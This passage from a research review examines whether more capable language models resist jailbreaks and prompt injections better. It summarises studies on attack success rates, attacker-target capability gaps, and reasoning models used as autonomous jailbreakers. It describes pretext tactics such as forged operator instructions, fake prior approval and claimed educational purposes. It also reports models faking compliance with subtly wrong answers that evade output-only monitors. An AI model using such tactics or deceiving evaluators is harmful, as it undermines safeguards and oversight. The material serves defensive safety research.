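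They suggest that complicated attacks overload a model, as Huang and colleagues proposed for hard codes, but they didn't test this. Five benchmarks are too few to establish the pattern, since they also differ in subject and length. Nikolić and colleagues found no such increase when they moved from primary-school maths to competition problems. The loss with PAIR was 91% on the easy questions and just over 80% on the hardest.

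A preliminary experiment at Anthropic suggests that attacks may reduce a model's performance much more when it has to carry out a long task. The researchers gave a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusal training 30 open-ended biology tasks, which involved using software tools and delegating work to other copies of the model. Its average score without an attack was 58.6%. Nine attacks reduced this score by 40% on average, compared with 8% to 15% on the ordinary questions.

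Much of this loss may come from making the model work in code throughout, which a pretext doesn't require. Without that instruction, the model decoded the request once and did the rest of the work in plain text. The researchers assumed that a monitor would notice this, so they told the model to stay in code, which it managed only part of the time. But the four unencoded attacks also reduced the score by more than 10%, and one of them by 76%, so working in code can't explain all of the loss. The researchers had adapted these attacks from single questions, and a practised attacker might adapt them better.

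### Equal success rates, unequal danger

None of these taxes measures how often attacks succeed. The Anthropic team applied its attacks to harmless questions and measured how much ability the model kept, whether or not the same attacks would have got past the model's safety training. A model could therefore have a very low tax and still refuse nearly every harmful request.

Given these results, the same attack success rate can yield more correct answers from a more capable model. Suppose an attack gets Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 to answer 30 of every 100 harmful requests, and that those answers are as accurate as each model's average answer on GPQA under attack. The attacker would get about 12 correct answers from Haiku and 26 from Opus with maximum reasoning. Opus would have to comply with no more than about 13% of requests to provide as few correct answers as Haiku.

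Opus answers about 1.4 times as many of the questions correctly as Haiku without an attack, and 2.2 times as many with one, so part of the difference under attack is unrelated to the attack itself. In this example, a more capable model must be considerably harder to deceive just to keep the number of useful harmful answers the same.

The calculation assumes, as Zhu and colleagues do, that accuracy on harmless science questions carries over to harmful ones. They recommend that developers not rely on the jailbreak tax to argue that a model is safe unless they have tested the specific combination of model, attack and task.

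### Convincing answers that are wrong

Even StrongREJECT can count a useless answer as a success, because it rates how convincing an answer is without checking whether it is true. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) gave it 154 answers from models that had responded to harmful requests with deliberately wrong information. It counted 95.5% of them as successes. When they rearranged the steps of ordinary how-to guides into an order that couldn't work, StrongREJECT's verdict changed only 1.5% of the time.

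The team's method looks up each step on the web and checks the order of the steps. On three of four public benchmarks, it rejected 22.1% to 51.0% of sampled attacks previously counted as successes. It also passed 42.2% of the deliberately wrong answers, although nobody had confirmed that each one was wrong.

*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* reports that some leading models sometimes fake compliance with harmful requests by giving answers that sound dangerous but contain subtle errors, and that more capable models do this better. These answers fooled every monitor in the study that looked only at a model's output, but checking the models' internal activity could reliably detect them.

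Whether models sabotaged their answers varied unpredictably, even within the same family, so sabotage isn't a dependable defence. But where it occurs, a stronger model's convincing answer may be less useful to an attacker than the model's ability suggests. Tests like Anthropic's wouldn't detect this because they use harmless questions, and a model has no reason to sabotage its answers to those.

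## Comparisons of robustness across many models

Researchers can also rank many models by capability and check whether the ranking predicts how well they resist attacks. They usually report a rank correlation, which is 1 if the more capable of any two models always resists better, −1 if it always resists worse, and 0 if capability makes no consistent difference. Some papers correlate capability with resistance and others with attack success, so a positive correlation can mean that more capable models resist better or worse, depending on the paper. When all are expressed in terms of resistance, the published correlations for language models range from about −0.55 to 0.82, depending largely on the kind of test.

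### Three sizes of model in 2022

In an early comparison at Anthropic, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, had 324 crowdworkers try to get harmful statements out of chat models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. The workers made 38,961 attempts. Each size came in four versions:

- a plain model whose prompt contained one example conversation
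- the same model with 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour in its prompt
- a model that wrote 16 answers and showed the worker the two that a separate scoring model rated least harmful
- a model trained by reinforcement learning to earn high ratings from the scoring model

Only the last version became harder to attack as it grew, and only on one of two measures. The scoring model gave its larger models better harmlessness scores, but the workers' ratings of their own success showed no clear trend with size. The scoring model wasn't a neutral measure, because these models had been trained to score well on it. The researchers had also trained each model with a scoring model of the same size, so the largest model had learned from the largest scoring model.

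The workers' ratings are also flawed, because people disagreed about what counted as success. When reviewers rated a sample of the conversations again, agreement was only 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Ratings this noisy could easily hide a modest trend.

The study also contains little about false stories. The researchers found informally that their trained model would produce offensive text if asked to play a malevolent character, but they noted that their released data lacked such attacks.

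### Size with and without safety training

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested many more model sizes, including Pythia models from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion. Most of their tests were classification tasks, such as deciding whether an email is spam, because these have a clear right answer. An attack succeeded if it made a model change a correct answer to a wrong one. Each attack added a short string of tokens to the text, chosen either at random or by searching for the most effective string.

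Among models without safety training, larger ones weren't reliably more robust. When Pythia models judged film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest nearly every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On a task that compared the lengths of two words, size gave no protection. The Qwen models were similarly inconsistent.

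The results were more regular for the chat versions of Qwen2.5, which had been through safety training. On harmful requests, each larger model resisted the added strings better than the next smaller one. The researchers counted only requests that a model had refused before the attack, which made up 56% of the requests for the smallest model and 98% for the largest. The smallest model did worst even though it was probably tested only on the requests that were easiest to refuse.

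Howe and colleagues think larger models resisted better because they learn more from each safety example. They tested this on the classifiers with adversarial training, in which developers attack a model, train it on the attacked examples with the correct answers, and repeat. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of resistance, but they used more computation in total because each round required more. The training preserved any initial advantage they had over smaller models but didn't increase it.

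Larger models were also somewhat better at applying the training to a changed attack. When the researchers moved the string from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through, the large models kept most of their protection, more than the small ones did. When they moved it to the beginning, no model was well protected.

Howe and colleagues then asked whether attackers or defenders gain more from extra computation. For a model of fixed size, they estimated how much computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time after a given amount of adversarial training. The relationship was roughly:

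**attacker's computation ∝ (defender's computation)^s, with s below 1**

If s were 0.5, a defender who doubled the training compute would increase the compute needed for an attack by only 41%, so an attacker who also doubled their compute would more than offset the extra training. Attackers had this advantage at every model size in the study. But larger models were harder to attack to begin with, and the researchers think that if this trend continues, large enough models could take more compute to attack than to defend.

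That forecast goes well beyond the sizes they tested, and it concerns attacks that get stronger with more computation. These attacks use strings of odd tokens, which, unlike pretexts, contain no claim for a model to believe or doubt. The finding that larger models learn more from safety examples may still carry over to pretexts. Wang, Qin and colleagues found something similar with their two Llama models. The larger one resisted role play less well after ordinary refusal training but caught up after both had learned to reason about safety.

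### Opposite results of about the same size

Across models from many companies, the evidence points in both directions. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined 26 chat models. They combined each model's results on 12 ordinary benchmarks into a single capability score, using the combination on which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then correlated this score with the share of attacks that each model withstood:

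| Test | Correlation of capability with resistance |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak templates that people shared online | −0.31 |
| Jailbreaks that another language model wrote and refined (TAP) | −0.43 |
| Strings of tokens found by search (GCG) | −0.28 |
| Ordinary questions with typos, rewording and distracting sentences (AdvGLUE) | 0.66 |
| Ordinary questions that people wrote to trick older models (ANLI) | 0.82 |

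More capable models did somewhat worse against all three kinds of jailbreak and much better on the last two tests. Those tests contain no harmful requests. A model passes by giving the right answer despite the distraction, so general ability helps directly, whereas with jailbreaks it can also help the attacker. The correlations for jailbreaks were weaker, at −0.15, −0.23 and −0.09, when the researchers ranked models by the computation used in training.

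The AI Security Institute's figure, introduced earlier, has the opposite sign. It comes from a public contest that the institute held with the company Gray Swan AI in spring 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules in 44 simulated workplaces. The agents ran on 22 models, and more than 60,000 of the attempts succeeded.

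The institute compared the models' resistance with their GPQA scores and found an R² of 0.097. In a straight-line fit, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, the square root of R². Davies (2025), a member of the institute, confirms in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that more capable models did slightly better. He also calls GPQA a flawed measure of capability.

One comparison therefore gives −0.31 for jailbreaks shared online and the other gives 0.31 for attacks from a contest. Both could easily be due to chance. For a correlation r across n independent models, the plausible range is roughly:

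**tanh(arctanh(r) ± 1.96 ÷ √(n − 3))**

With 26 models, a measured correlation of −0.31 is compatible with a true value anywhere from −0.62 to 0.09. The contest organisers ran their selected attacks on 19 models. If the institute's figure covers the same 19, the true value could be anywhere from −0.17 to 0.67. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.31 from zero would require about 40 independent models, and more in practice, because models from one company share data and training methods and so aren't fully independent.

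The choice of models could also have produced the difference in sign. The most capable model whose scores Ren and colleagues print is Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B. The same company's smaller Mistral-7B answered 46% of undisguised harmful requests in Niloy and Rahaman's test. In the contest, Anthropic's Claude models were the most robust. Capability will look harmful if the companies with the most capable models have done little safety work, and protective if they have done a lot.

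When the organisers tested models with attacks from the contest, capability and robustness were only loosely connected. For example, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable but differed substantially in robustness. GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o and scored better on benchmarks, without a matching gain in robustness.

### Small models that can't follow the attack

The range of sizes also matters, because very small models may not understand an elaborate attack. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, tested 59 models with 135 million to 5 billion parameters, using 70 harmful questions and 12 methods, including asking the question directly. Averaged across methods, model size had almost no correlation with attack success (0.11).

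The average hid opposite trends among the attack methods. Two methods that wrap the question in a long, readable prompt worked better on larger models. The correlation between size and success was 0.44 for a method that automatically varies jailbreak templates written by people, and 0.50 for one that combines a detailed template with an added string. When the researchers ranked the models by MMLU score instead of size, more capable models tended to be better at refusing plain harmful questions (a correlation of −0.71 with attack success) but worse at resisting the detailed template (0.55) and conversations that begin harmlessly and gradually turn harmful (0.54).

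These correlations cover 59 models and remain significant after correction for the number of tests, so they are less likely to be due to chance than those from smaller studies. But they describe models that are only just becoming able to follow such prompts. The model families most resistant to complicated attacks also gave the least relevant answers to them, as rated by an automated judge. In the formula from the start of this report, much of the rise in attack success came from a higher comprehension rate, which can't rise further once models understand every prompt.

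The published results for the Qwen3 family suggest what may happen next. The 14-billion-parameter model is one of two larger ones that the researchers added for comparison:

| Qwen3 model | Plain questions | Persuasion prompts | Templates shared online | Varied templates | Detailed template with added string |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 35.7% | 44.0% | 17.4% | 48.6% | 41.4% |
| 1.7B | 24.3% | 37.4% | 36.0% | 70.0% | 60.0% |
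| 4B | 22.9% | 31.1% | 26.6% | 48.6% | 70.0% |
| 14B | 20.0% | 33.7% | 21.1% | 10.0% | 95.7% |

For both kinds of template without an added string, success rose from the smallest model to the next and then fell. This is consistent with models first becoming able to follow a story and later becoming better at refusing it. A researcher who tested only the two smallest models would conclude that size makes these attacks more effective, while one who tested only the three largest would conclude the reverse. Success in the last column keeps rising with size, so larger models aren't better at resisting every attack. The results cover one model family and 70 questions, so the smaller differences may be noise.

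The pattern was different in the SmolLM family, where the success rate of persuasion prompts rose from 26.0% at 135 million parameters to 50.3% at 1.7 billion. Plain questions succeeded more often at both sizes, with rates of 48.6% and 71.4%. The models had so little resistance that an attacker gained nothing by giving them a reason, and the extra wording probably made the requests harder for them to follow.

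### Effort against capability

Safety training can change a model's resistance far more than the correlations with capability would suggest. Wang, He and colleagues compared three 1.5-billion-parameter models that had learned to reason from examples written by larger DeepSeek models. Attacks succeeded 28.9% of the time on average against the ordinary version, but only 6.7% and 1.6% against two versions whose examples included reasoning about safety. One of these had learned from the STAR-1 examples, which made some other models refuse many more harmless requests, so part of the gain may come from indiscriminate caution.

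The clearest evidence of how much effort it takes to break commercial systems comes from two timed attacks by the AI Security Institute. The time an expert needed to break a leading system rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours within six months. The expert broke the first system with a method that was already public but had to invent a new one for the second. Davies calls attack time a rough measure, and two systems are too few to establish a trend, but the roughly 40-fold increase is much larger than anything he sees in the contest data as capability rises.

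The AI Security Institute attributes this kind of progress to safety training, monitoring conversations in real time, and finding and fixing jailbreaks faster. Only safety training necessarily changes how the model responds to a pretext. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 harmful requests that come with a pretext, and its developer adds a filter that blocks 38 of those answers. The attack success rate falls from 40% to 2%, but the model is as easy to deceive as before.

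Filtering is also easier than the model's task in one respect, because a filter that checks only for dangerous instructions in the answer can block them without determining whether the user is really a teacher or a security tester. However, it will also block the answer for people who told the truth.

Like Wei and colleagues, the institute warns that a filter built on a weaker model may miss requests written in a language or code that only the main model can read.

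Results from 2026 fit the view that developers' choices matter more than capability. FAR.AI, a research organisation, ran the same tests on four leading systems and estimated what it would cost to make each one reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be made to help for less than $300. FAR.AI then proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that some developers already use. Its tests covered each system's safeguards as a whole, so they don't show which models were better at judging pretexts.

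A newer public contest reached a similar conclusion about attacks that hide instructions in material an AI agent reads. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 participants made about 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, and a model's family and training method predicted its robustness better than its capability did. Attacks that beat the most robust models also worked on others 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that beat less robust models rarely worked on more robust ones. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Gray Swan held such contests repeatedly until August 2026, so researchers may soon be able to follow the same attacks across several generations of models.

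Defensive effort doesn't keep models robust for long, because attackers improve too. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

The effect of safety effort may also depend on a model's capability. If larger models learn more from each safety example, as Howe and colleagues found for classifiers, the same effort should produce more resistance in a more capable model. A weak correlation between capability and robustness across companies can't rule this out, since companies put such different amounts of effort into safety.

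### Which comparisons involve false stories

Most of these studies reveal little about pretexts. Howe and colleagues used strings of tokens, and the 2026 contest used hidden instructions. The AI Security Institute doesn't describe the jailbreaks behind its timings, so it's unclear whether they involved a false story.

Some attacks in the 2025 contest did use pretexts. Attackers commonly forged new instructions from the system's operator, inserted fake reasoning that made the model appear to have already approved the request, or lied about the setting by claiming that a new session had begun or that the details of the current one had changed. In one scenario, the agent's instructions gave the user's age as 14, and attackers still got Claude 3.7 Sonnet to help buy a gun. But the organisers didn't publish success rates for each strategy, so the correlation of 0.31 can't be broken down by whether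 the attacks relied on a lie.

Ren and colleagues also tested jailbreaks shared online, which are closer to pretexts because many of them give the model a character to play or an invented situation. The correlation of −0.31 they found is the best evidence from a broad set of models that capability makes pretexts more effective, but it isn't statistically distinguishable from zero.

Niloy and Rahaman tested stories separately from other attacks, though on only seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their hypothetical prompts placed a request in an imagined, fictional or educational setting, and their role-play prompts gave the model an unrestricted character:

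| Model | Hypothetical stories | Role play | Disguised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82% | 2% | 60% |
| Mistral-7B | 94% | 62% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% | 6% | 62% |
| Llama-3-8B | 18% | 2% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 6% | 60% |
| Gemma2-9B | 56% | 14% | 56% |
| Phi-4-14B | 32% | 6% | 62% |

Larger models tended to be better at resisting hypothetical stories. The rank correlation between model size and attack success, calculated from these figures, is −0.64, the same as for all the attacks together. It is 0.22 for role play and −0.19 for disguised text, so the overall trend comes mainly from hypothetical stories. With only seven models, though, the true correlation for hypothetical stories could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.94 to 0.22. The success rates also include partly harmful answers, and they may be too high, because a non-expert's preliminary check of the answers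 found much less harm than the automated judge did.

Among the Llama models, the type of pretext mattered a lot. The 3-billion-parameter model refused nearly all the role play but answered 82% of the hypothetical requests, compared with 18% and 26% for the two 8-billion-parameter models. Developers have had years to train models against well-known characters, and even a small model can learn to reject them. A made-up educational purpose looks much more like an ordinary request, so a model may need better judgement to recognise it.

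Training a model against one kind of attack only partly protects it against false reasons. Wang, He and colleagues repeatedly attacked three vulnerable small models with the detailed template and trained them to refuse it. The template's success rate fell to zero. The success rate of persuasion prompts, which the training didn't include, fell from about 50% to 19%, and conversations that gradually turned harmful worked almost as often as before.

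## Attacker capability set against target capability

The comparisons across many models mostly kept the attacks the same and changed the target. But language models also write attacks, and progress that helps a new model recognize a pretext may also help it invent a more convincing one. Whether a new model is more vulnerable than its predecessor therefore depends on the attacker. It may be harder for last year's attackers to fool but no harder for this year's.

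### Six hundred pairings

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) varied the capability of both attackers and targets, which they measured by scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. They tested attacker models against 29 targets, in more than 600 pairings, and allowed up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful behaviours. The four attack methods imitate human testers rather than using codes or strings of odd tokens, so the results are more relevant to pretext-based attacks than those of most comparisons of this size.

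More capable models were better attackers and harder targets, and attack success fell quickly once the target's score passed the attacker's. Attack success also correlated more strongly with the attacker's scores in the social sciences than with its scores in technical subjects. This makes sense if the attacks work mainly by persuasion, and Panfilov and colleagues conclude that companies should measure and control how persuasive and manipulative their models are. The correlation doesn't prove that knowing psychology makes a model a better liar, because a model's scores in different subjects tend to rise together, and something else about the models that do well in social science could explain the result.

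### From a gap to a success rate

The team summarised these trends in a formula. It first converts each score *p*, between 0 and 1, into a logit, which is the natural logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). Then:

**capability gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)**

**logit(attack success rate) = k × capability gap + b**

Here *k* is how steeply success rises as the attacker's advantage grows, and *b* sets the success rate when the two sides are equal. The researchers fitted the formula to each target separately, and the median values were *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79. With these values, an attacker succeeds on 31% of behaviours against a target with the same score. It needs a score of about 0.90 for an even chance against a target that scores 0.85.

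Logits give extra weight to differences near the top of the scale. A rise from 0.85 to 0.95, which removes two thirds of a model's mistakes, counts three times as much as a rise from 0.50 to 0.60.

Panfilov and colleagues use the formula to forecast the success rate of human attackers, whom they give a score of 0.898, or a logit of 2.18. A target that scores 0.85 has a logit of 1.73, so the gap is 0.44. The formula multiplies this gap by 1.73 and subtracts 0.79 to get −0.03, which corresponds to a predicted success rate of 49%. A target that scores 0.95 has a logit of 2.94, which changes the gap to −0.77 and lowers the predicted success rate to 11%.

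The same calculation works for other attackers:

| Attacker's score | Success against a target scoring 0.85 | Success against a target scoring 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 9% | 1% |
| 0.898 (human) | 49% | 11% |
| 0.95 | 79% | 31% |

Every attacker succeeds less often against a stronger target. But as attackers improve, their success rate against a fixed target rises, from 9% to 79% in the middle column. If both sides improve by the same number of logits, the success rate doesn't change.

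Based on this, Panfilov and colleagues predict that human testers may become ineffective against future models, because people's abilities stay roughly fixed. They also predict that improvements in freely downloadable models will put systems already in use at greater risk. A company can retire an old model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded.

### How far the forecast can be trusted

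The evidence is stronger for the attacker's half of the formula than for the target's. For any one target, the formula can be rearranged as:

**logit(attack success rate) = k × logit(attacker's score) + [b − k × logit(target's score)]**

Everything in the square brackets is constant for that target. Testing it with different attackers gives the value of *k* and the value of the whole bracket, but can't show how much of the bracket is due to the target's score. That requires comparing targets, which differ in more than capability. Early Llama models don't fit the trend, and safety training varies between model families. The forecast about human testers depends on this weaker evidence from comparing targets, since it holds the attacker fixed and makes the target more capable.

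An academic test also measures both skills only indirectly. Someone can be good at inventing cover stories without knowing much chemistry or law, and a person who has a strong model write the prompts is not limited by their own score. Small errors in scores near the top of the scale can also greatly change the forecast. If the stronger target scored 0.97 instead of 0.95, the forecast for human attackers would fall from 11% to 5%.

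People also keep trying. If 11% of requests succeed within 25 tries, about two thirds would succeed within 250, assuming every request is equally hard and every try is independent. Real requests vary in difficulty, and some might never succeed. But people learn from their failures and tell one another what worked. In the 2026 contest on hidden instructions, attacks that beat the most robust models often worked on other models too.

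Better attack methods can raise success rates even if the attacker's and target's benchmark scores stay the same. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares fixed jailbreak templates with a separate attacker trained by reinforcement learning for each target model. The templates succeeded against GPT-OSS-20B 12.2% of the time, while the trained attacker succeeded 94% of the time. For Phi-4-reasoning, the rates were 30.0% and 97%. Testing with only the templates would have greatly overestimated both models' robustness.

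*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that trained attackers also got better at goals they hadn't practised, even when a different kind of grader judged success. Because the models practised attacking rather than answering exam questions, their benchmark scores may be a poor measure of what they gained.

### Reasoning models that run their own attacks

*Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) used four reasoning models as attackers (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B) without giving them special training. Each attacker received a harmful goal and general instructions, then held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine targets, and could plan in private before every message. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 scored each reply from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for detailed instructions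 that a layperson could follow. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 were also targets, so they graded some of their own replies, but the judges' average scores closely matched the researchers' own on a sample of 100 replies.

The paper's headline success rate of 97.14% is the share of harmful goals (68 of 70) that drew at least one reply with the top score from any of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. The share of individual replies with the top score was much lower, ranging from 2.3% for goals about drugs to 7.9% for cybercrime.

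The attacking models relied heavily on pretexts. They used flattery or tried to build rapport in about 85% of their messages, claimed an educational or research purpose in 69%, and described a hypothetical situation in 66%. About 44% contained dense technical language. Most of these tactics came from the models' instructions, and a short order to jailbreak the target without such guidance didn't seem to work.

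To test whether reasoning mattered, Hagendorff and colleagues gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model as DeepSeek-R1 but doesn't reason before answering. Only 4 of the 900 replies it drew got the top score, and the average score was 0.89, compared with 1.85 for R1. The test used just ten of the goals, but the difference in average score is large, so reasoning seems to help a model attack.

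Reasoning alone didn't make a model an effective attacker. Qwen3 235B also reasons, but it averaged only 0.55, lower than V3. It often told the target which persuasive tactics it was going to use, and sometimes it dropped its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. After obtaining harmful material, DeepSeek-R1 often withdrew, recognising what had happened and raising ethical objections, whereas Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more. Success as an attacker therefore depended partly on whether a model would go through with the attack, which a benchmark of academic questions doesn't measure.

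The targets differed just as much. Across all four attackers, Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-scoring reply for only 2 of the 70 goals (3%). The share was 33% for Llama 3.1 70B, 61% for GPT-4o, 71% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 90% for DeepSeek-V3. Llama 3.1 70B was older than Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 but gave top-scoring replies for far fewer goals than either.

Hagendorff and colleagues worry mainly about what they call "alignment regression", in which each generation of models may weaken the safety of earlier ones by becoming better at attacking them. Their results support the claim about attackers, at least in the comparison of R1 with V3, but don't show that targets were getting worse. A simple defence also worked well. When the researchers added a fixed reminder to every incoming message, telling the target to refuse if the conversation had turned harmful, only 5 of R1's 900 prompts drew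 a top-scoring reply. They didn't measure how many honest users the reminder would have put off.

### Stronger attackers in 2026

In most of the more recent experiments, stronger models make better attackers. *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (2026) describes attacker models that tried to get a target to write one-sided essays against the scientific consensus on six topics. Against the same 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 target, larger Qwen attackers did better than smaller ones, and Claude Opus 4.7, which had not been trained to attack, did better still. Weak attackers failed even over several turns.

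The experiment also tested weaker targets, and attacks on them succeeded even on the hardest topics, such as Holocaust denial, which frontier targets had almost always refused. This fits Panfilov and colleagues' finding that attack success depends on the capability of both the attacker and the target, although the targets' safety training may also have differed.

A different ability seems to matter when the attack is more technical. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) set several attacker models against Gemini 4 Argon. It suggests that a model's skill at prompt injection goes with its skill in other areas of computer security, whereas Panfilov and colleagues found that skill at jailbreaking went with skill in social science. The difference probably comes from the attacks. A jailbreak has to make a request for forbidden information seem acceptable,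 while instructions planted for an AI agent have to make a harmful action look like a necessary step in its work. As an attacker, Gemini 4 Argon was better than weaker models at disguising harmful actions in this way. Copies of it working as a team also abandoned failing strategies sooner and concentrated on promising ones.

Size doesn't always make a better attacker. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), the attacks tested whether a target's answers stayed faithful, not whether it refused harmful requests:

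| Attacker | Success against Llama-3.1-8B | Success against Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.2% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2-7B | 4.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2-72B | 6.7% | 7.3% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 7.5% | 6.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10.3% | 13.0% |

The larger Llama and Qwen models attacked better than the smaller ones, but the small Phi-3.5-mini beat every other attacker, including its own larger relative. The two most successful attackers against the larger Llama target did better against it than against the smaller one, so the larger target's advantage depended on the attacker. These attacks needed no harmful request, so they are only a loose guide to jailbreaks, but they show that attacking skill can differ greatly between model families at similar sizes.

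Practice against easy targets doesn't prepare an attacker for hard ones. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) tested ways of training a model to write prompt injections. An attacker trained with one earlier method, against an undefended 8-billion-parameter Llama and a frontier model together, never succeeded against either of two GPT-5.6 models, even with ten tries. Training first against GPT-5-nano and then against one of the GPT-5.6 models produced a success rate of at most 1.6%. The attacker needed a target of intermediate difficulty between those two. An attacker that almost never succeeds has little to learn from, which may partly explain why success falls so quickly once a target becomes more capable than the attacker.

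This is an obstacle for attackers with few resources, but less of one for a company with many models to train against. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker trained through self-play, in which attacking and defending models improve against each other. The attacker had some success against every model it trained against, and succeeded up to nearly twice as often against earlier GPT-5 models as against newer ones. Its developers still expect human testers to find kinds of attack that it missed, which is a reason to think people will remain useful as attackers even if models outperform them at variations on known methods.

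### Seeing through the story or refusing it anyway

A more capable target may resist attacks because it recognises false stories, or because its developer gave it more safety training. Panfilov and colleagues' formula can't distinguish between these explanations, because it represents the target only by its benchmark score. If recognition explains the trend, resistance should improve with capability even without extra safety training, but a more capable model without that training may be no more resistant if the training is the cause.

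There is good evidence that safety training can have an enormous effect on its own. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* gives results for the same models before and after training. The method extends the consistency training described earlier to a model's internal activity, and a new attacker then trained from scratch against each version:

| Target | Success before training | Success after training |
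|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 14% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 33% |

Panfilov and colleagues' median slope gives a rough idea of the size of these changes, although the attackers and requests were different. By that slope, a target that scored 0.50 on the benchmark would have to reach about 0.99 for capability alone to reduce attack success from 94% to 1%. The true rate after training could be as high as 6%, but matching even that would require a score of about 0.96. General progress would take a long time to match the effect of this training on a model of fixed size.

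Capability may still affect how much a model gains from the training, though the advantage of size depended on the method. Qwen3-8B ended at 0% and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B at 14%, a difference too large to put down to chance. Howe and colleagues likewise found that larger classifiers learned more from each round of training against attacks. With a second form of consistency training, however, the two Qwen models ended at 30% and 36%, a difference within the margin of error.

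Differences between targets can also matter more than differences in the defences around them. *ACEA* (2026) reports contests in which one model attacks a target while a separate system defends it. With the same attacker and the weakest defence, the attack succeeded in none of 30 rounds against one target and in 21 of 30 against another. *ACEA* attributes this to the targets' alignment, meaning how well their training had given them the intended behaviour. That is plausible, but differences in the targets' capability may also have contributed.

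None of these experiments shows what the target believed. A model could refuse because it found a contradiction in the story, because the wording resembled an attack from training, or because the request was unacceptable even if the story was true. Wang and colleagues' comparison of two Llama models trained on the same safety data comes closest to separating capability from safety training, but it found opposite results for persuasion and role play.

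Why a target refuses matters more as attackers improve. Better lies can defeat a target that relies on finding mistakes in the story, but not one that would refuse the request even if the story were true.
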